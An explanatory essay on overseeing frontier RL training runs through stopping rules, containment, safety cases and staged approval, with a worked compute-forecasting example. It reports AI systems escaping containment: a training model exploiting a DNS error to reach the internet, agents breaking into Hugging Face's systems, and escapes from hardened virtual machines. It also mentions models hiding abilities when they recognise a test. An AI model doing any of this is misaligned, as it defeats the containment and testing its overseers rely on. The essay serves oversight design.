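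Stopping points based on measured results reduce the danger within a step. The reviewer and the applicant agree in advance on results that will halt the run, such as a score on a cybersecurity test, and the applicant measures them while the model trains. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a similar practice, in which companies would set risk thresholds and safeguards beforehand and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The capability limits that OpenAI's leaders endorsed in November would work in much the same way, though InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them.

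A stopping rule can work even if every forecast was wrong, and stopping a run quickly is feasible. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to Raj, and it denies all requests if the service fails. Testing a run quickly is harder. Khatri and colleagues tested their longest run every 100 steps, or about every 1,350 GPU-hours, which would take 10,000 chips eight minutes. A test in which the model tries to break into a simulated network, using tens of millions of tokens, would take much longer. The reviewer has to make the run wait for the slow tests or limit how far it may go before the results arrive. A stopping rule doesn't protect against an ability that nobody tests for, or one that the model conceals because it recognises the test.

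### Stricter containment

Containment limits what a surprisingly capable model can do, much as the 787's steel battery enclosure limits the damage from a fire. It also requires the least disclosure, because inspectors can check a facility without learning the training recipe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models inside sandboxes and virtual machines on a cluster cut off from the internet.

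OpenAI's experience is a strong argument against relying on containment alone. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and got limited internet access from a network that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. OpenAI strengthened the environment and had its strongest models attack it. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

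Containment also ends when the developer releases the model or somebody steals it. Containment gives the reviewer time to test the model, but the tests still have to show that the model is safe enough to release.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

The closest precedent so far is OpenAI's decision to pause RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. There was also early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework.

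OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. It also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Its staff should pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

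Holding a large run until smaller runs have provided evidence is close to approving it in steps. But the statement quoted by Help Net Security doesn't specify what result would end the hold, and it left OpenAI to judge when it had enough evidence.

On 28 September, eight days after the DNS incident, OpenAI published guidelines for later runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term goal, because it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

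*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team writes a safety case, then another employee looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs. Auditors should get enough access to check the case.

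The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover RL training but not the use of models inside or outside the company. Their technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring, but not forecasting what the finished model will be able to do. A reviewer who adopted the guidelines unchanged would learn how well the applicant could control the run, but might learn little about how capable the model would become. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz called the full version "a good aspirational list". He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all.

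Every veto holder the guidelines name works for the company that wants the run. The dissenting report also depends on employees feeling free to dissent, and one written by someone who feared for their job would be of little use to a reviewer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company dismissed them from its safety staff, where Wang had co-led the safety-case programme. They said the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, though theirs is one side of a disputed story.

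By November OpenAI had adopted parts of the procedure. According to Raj, researchers now have to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI said in its 18 November post that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to release. It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

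Outsiders also gained access to the company's training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. The assessors can see source code, training data and copies of the model saved during training, depending on what they need. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Both accounts describe access and published reports but no outside veto, so in November, as in August, the company that wanted the run also decided whether it could go ahead.

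### An application for a million GPU-hours

Suppose a developer has tried a new RL method in pilots of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours and asks to run it for a million. The models trained in the pilots solved 20%, 27% and 35% of a set of difficult problems, and the reviewer has decided that a model which solves 60% needs much stronger safeguards. That threshold is a judgement, because nobody knows how to convert a test score into a probability of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, for example, defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

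Two curves familiar from RL forecasting fit these invented results. One is the straight line 20 + 15·log₁₀(C), where C is compute in thousands of GPU-hours. The other is the S-shaped curve 50/(1 + 1.5/C^0.544), which has a ceiling of 50%. A second S-shaped curve, 100/(1 + 4/C^0.333), has a ceiling of 100% and fits about as well.

| Compute (thousand GPU-hours) | Straight line | S-shaped, ceiling 50% | S-shaped, ceiling 100% |
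|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 27.4% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 42.2% | 40.5% | 43.7% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 44.5% | 53.7% |
| 300 | 57.2% | 46.8% | 62.6% |
| 1,000 | 65.0% | 48.3% | 71.4% |

The three curves stay within one point of each other throughout the pilot range, which is less than the sampling error of a 1,000-problem test. At a million GPU-hours, their forecasts range from 48% to 71%. Two are above the reviewer's limit and one is far below it, so the decision would depend on which formula is used, and the pilot results cannot show which is right. The request also relies on a hundredfold extrapolation, while Khatri and colleagues tested theirs over less than threefold. The reviewer should refuse to approve the million hours as a single request.

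The next step has to be large enough to tell the forecasts apart and small enough that even the highest stays below 60%. At 30,000 GPU-hours, neighbouring forecasts are less than two points apart. Khatri and colleagues' repeated runs had ceilings that differed by up to about two points, so a result at that size might not show which forecast is right. At 300,000 GPU-hours, the highest forecast is over 60%. At 100,000, the forecasts are 3.7 to 5.5 points apart and the highest is 54%, so the reviewer should approve the run up to that size.

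A tenfold step is still much longer than the forecasts researchers have tested, so the run should pause at 30,000 GPU-hours for a check. If the score is below 38% or above 46%, more than two points outside all three forecasts, the run should stay paused until the applicant can explain why. Otherwise the applicant records a new forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours, now only 3.3 times the compute used so far, and continues. The run should also halt automatically if the score ever reaches 55%. On the steepest of the three curves, going from 55% to 60% takes 85% more compute.

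The whole step should take place offline under close monitoring. At both stops, the reviewer should test directly for dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks with large inference budgets and help with biological weapons. The reviewer should also check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, since RL on mathematics alone weakened those refusals in the Berkeley experiments.

The result at 100,000 GPU-hours would guide the next decision:

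| Score | What it suggests | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 45% | A ceiling near 50% | Approve up to 300,000, with a halt at 50% |
| About 50% | The straight line, reaching 60% at about 460,000 | Approve up to 300,000, and require stronger safeguards before going further |
| About 54% | A higher ceiling, reaching 60% at about 220,000 | Require stronger safeguards before any more training |
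| Below 42%, or an earlier halt at 55% | None of the three curves | Keep the run paused until the applicant can explain the result |

This first step would cost the applicant little if the reviewer then approved the run. It is the first tenth of the requested run, so training can continue from the saved model as long as the settings stay the same. It takes ten hours on 10,000 chips. But if those chips sat idle for two weeks while the reviewer decided, the applicant would lose $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, over three times the price of the whole million-chip-hour run. The applicant could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but the reviewer should still commit to a deadline.

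A second review at 100,000 GPU-hours lets reviewers examine the model and add tests they had not thought of before. An applicant who believes in the 50% ceiling could reasonably ask to skip it and run the full million hours with only the automatic halt at 55%. If the applicant is right, the run never triggers the halt and skipping the review saves time. But the halt depends on one score, and other abilities may keep growing after that score levels off.

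If the pilots showed no problems and containment is good, the reviewer can accept the risk of a 30,000 GPU-hour run to learn which curve is right. Someone more cautious could object that even this is too much for a method nobody understands. If a pilot model had tried to break out of its sandbox, or the independent team had failed to reproduce the results, the reviewer would have to refuse any larger run and send the applicant back to the pilots.
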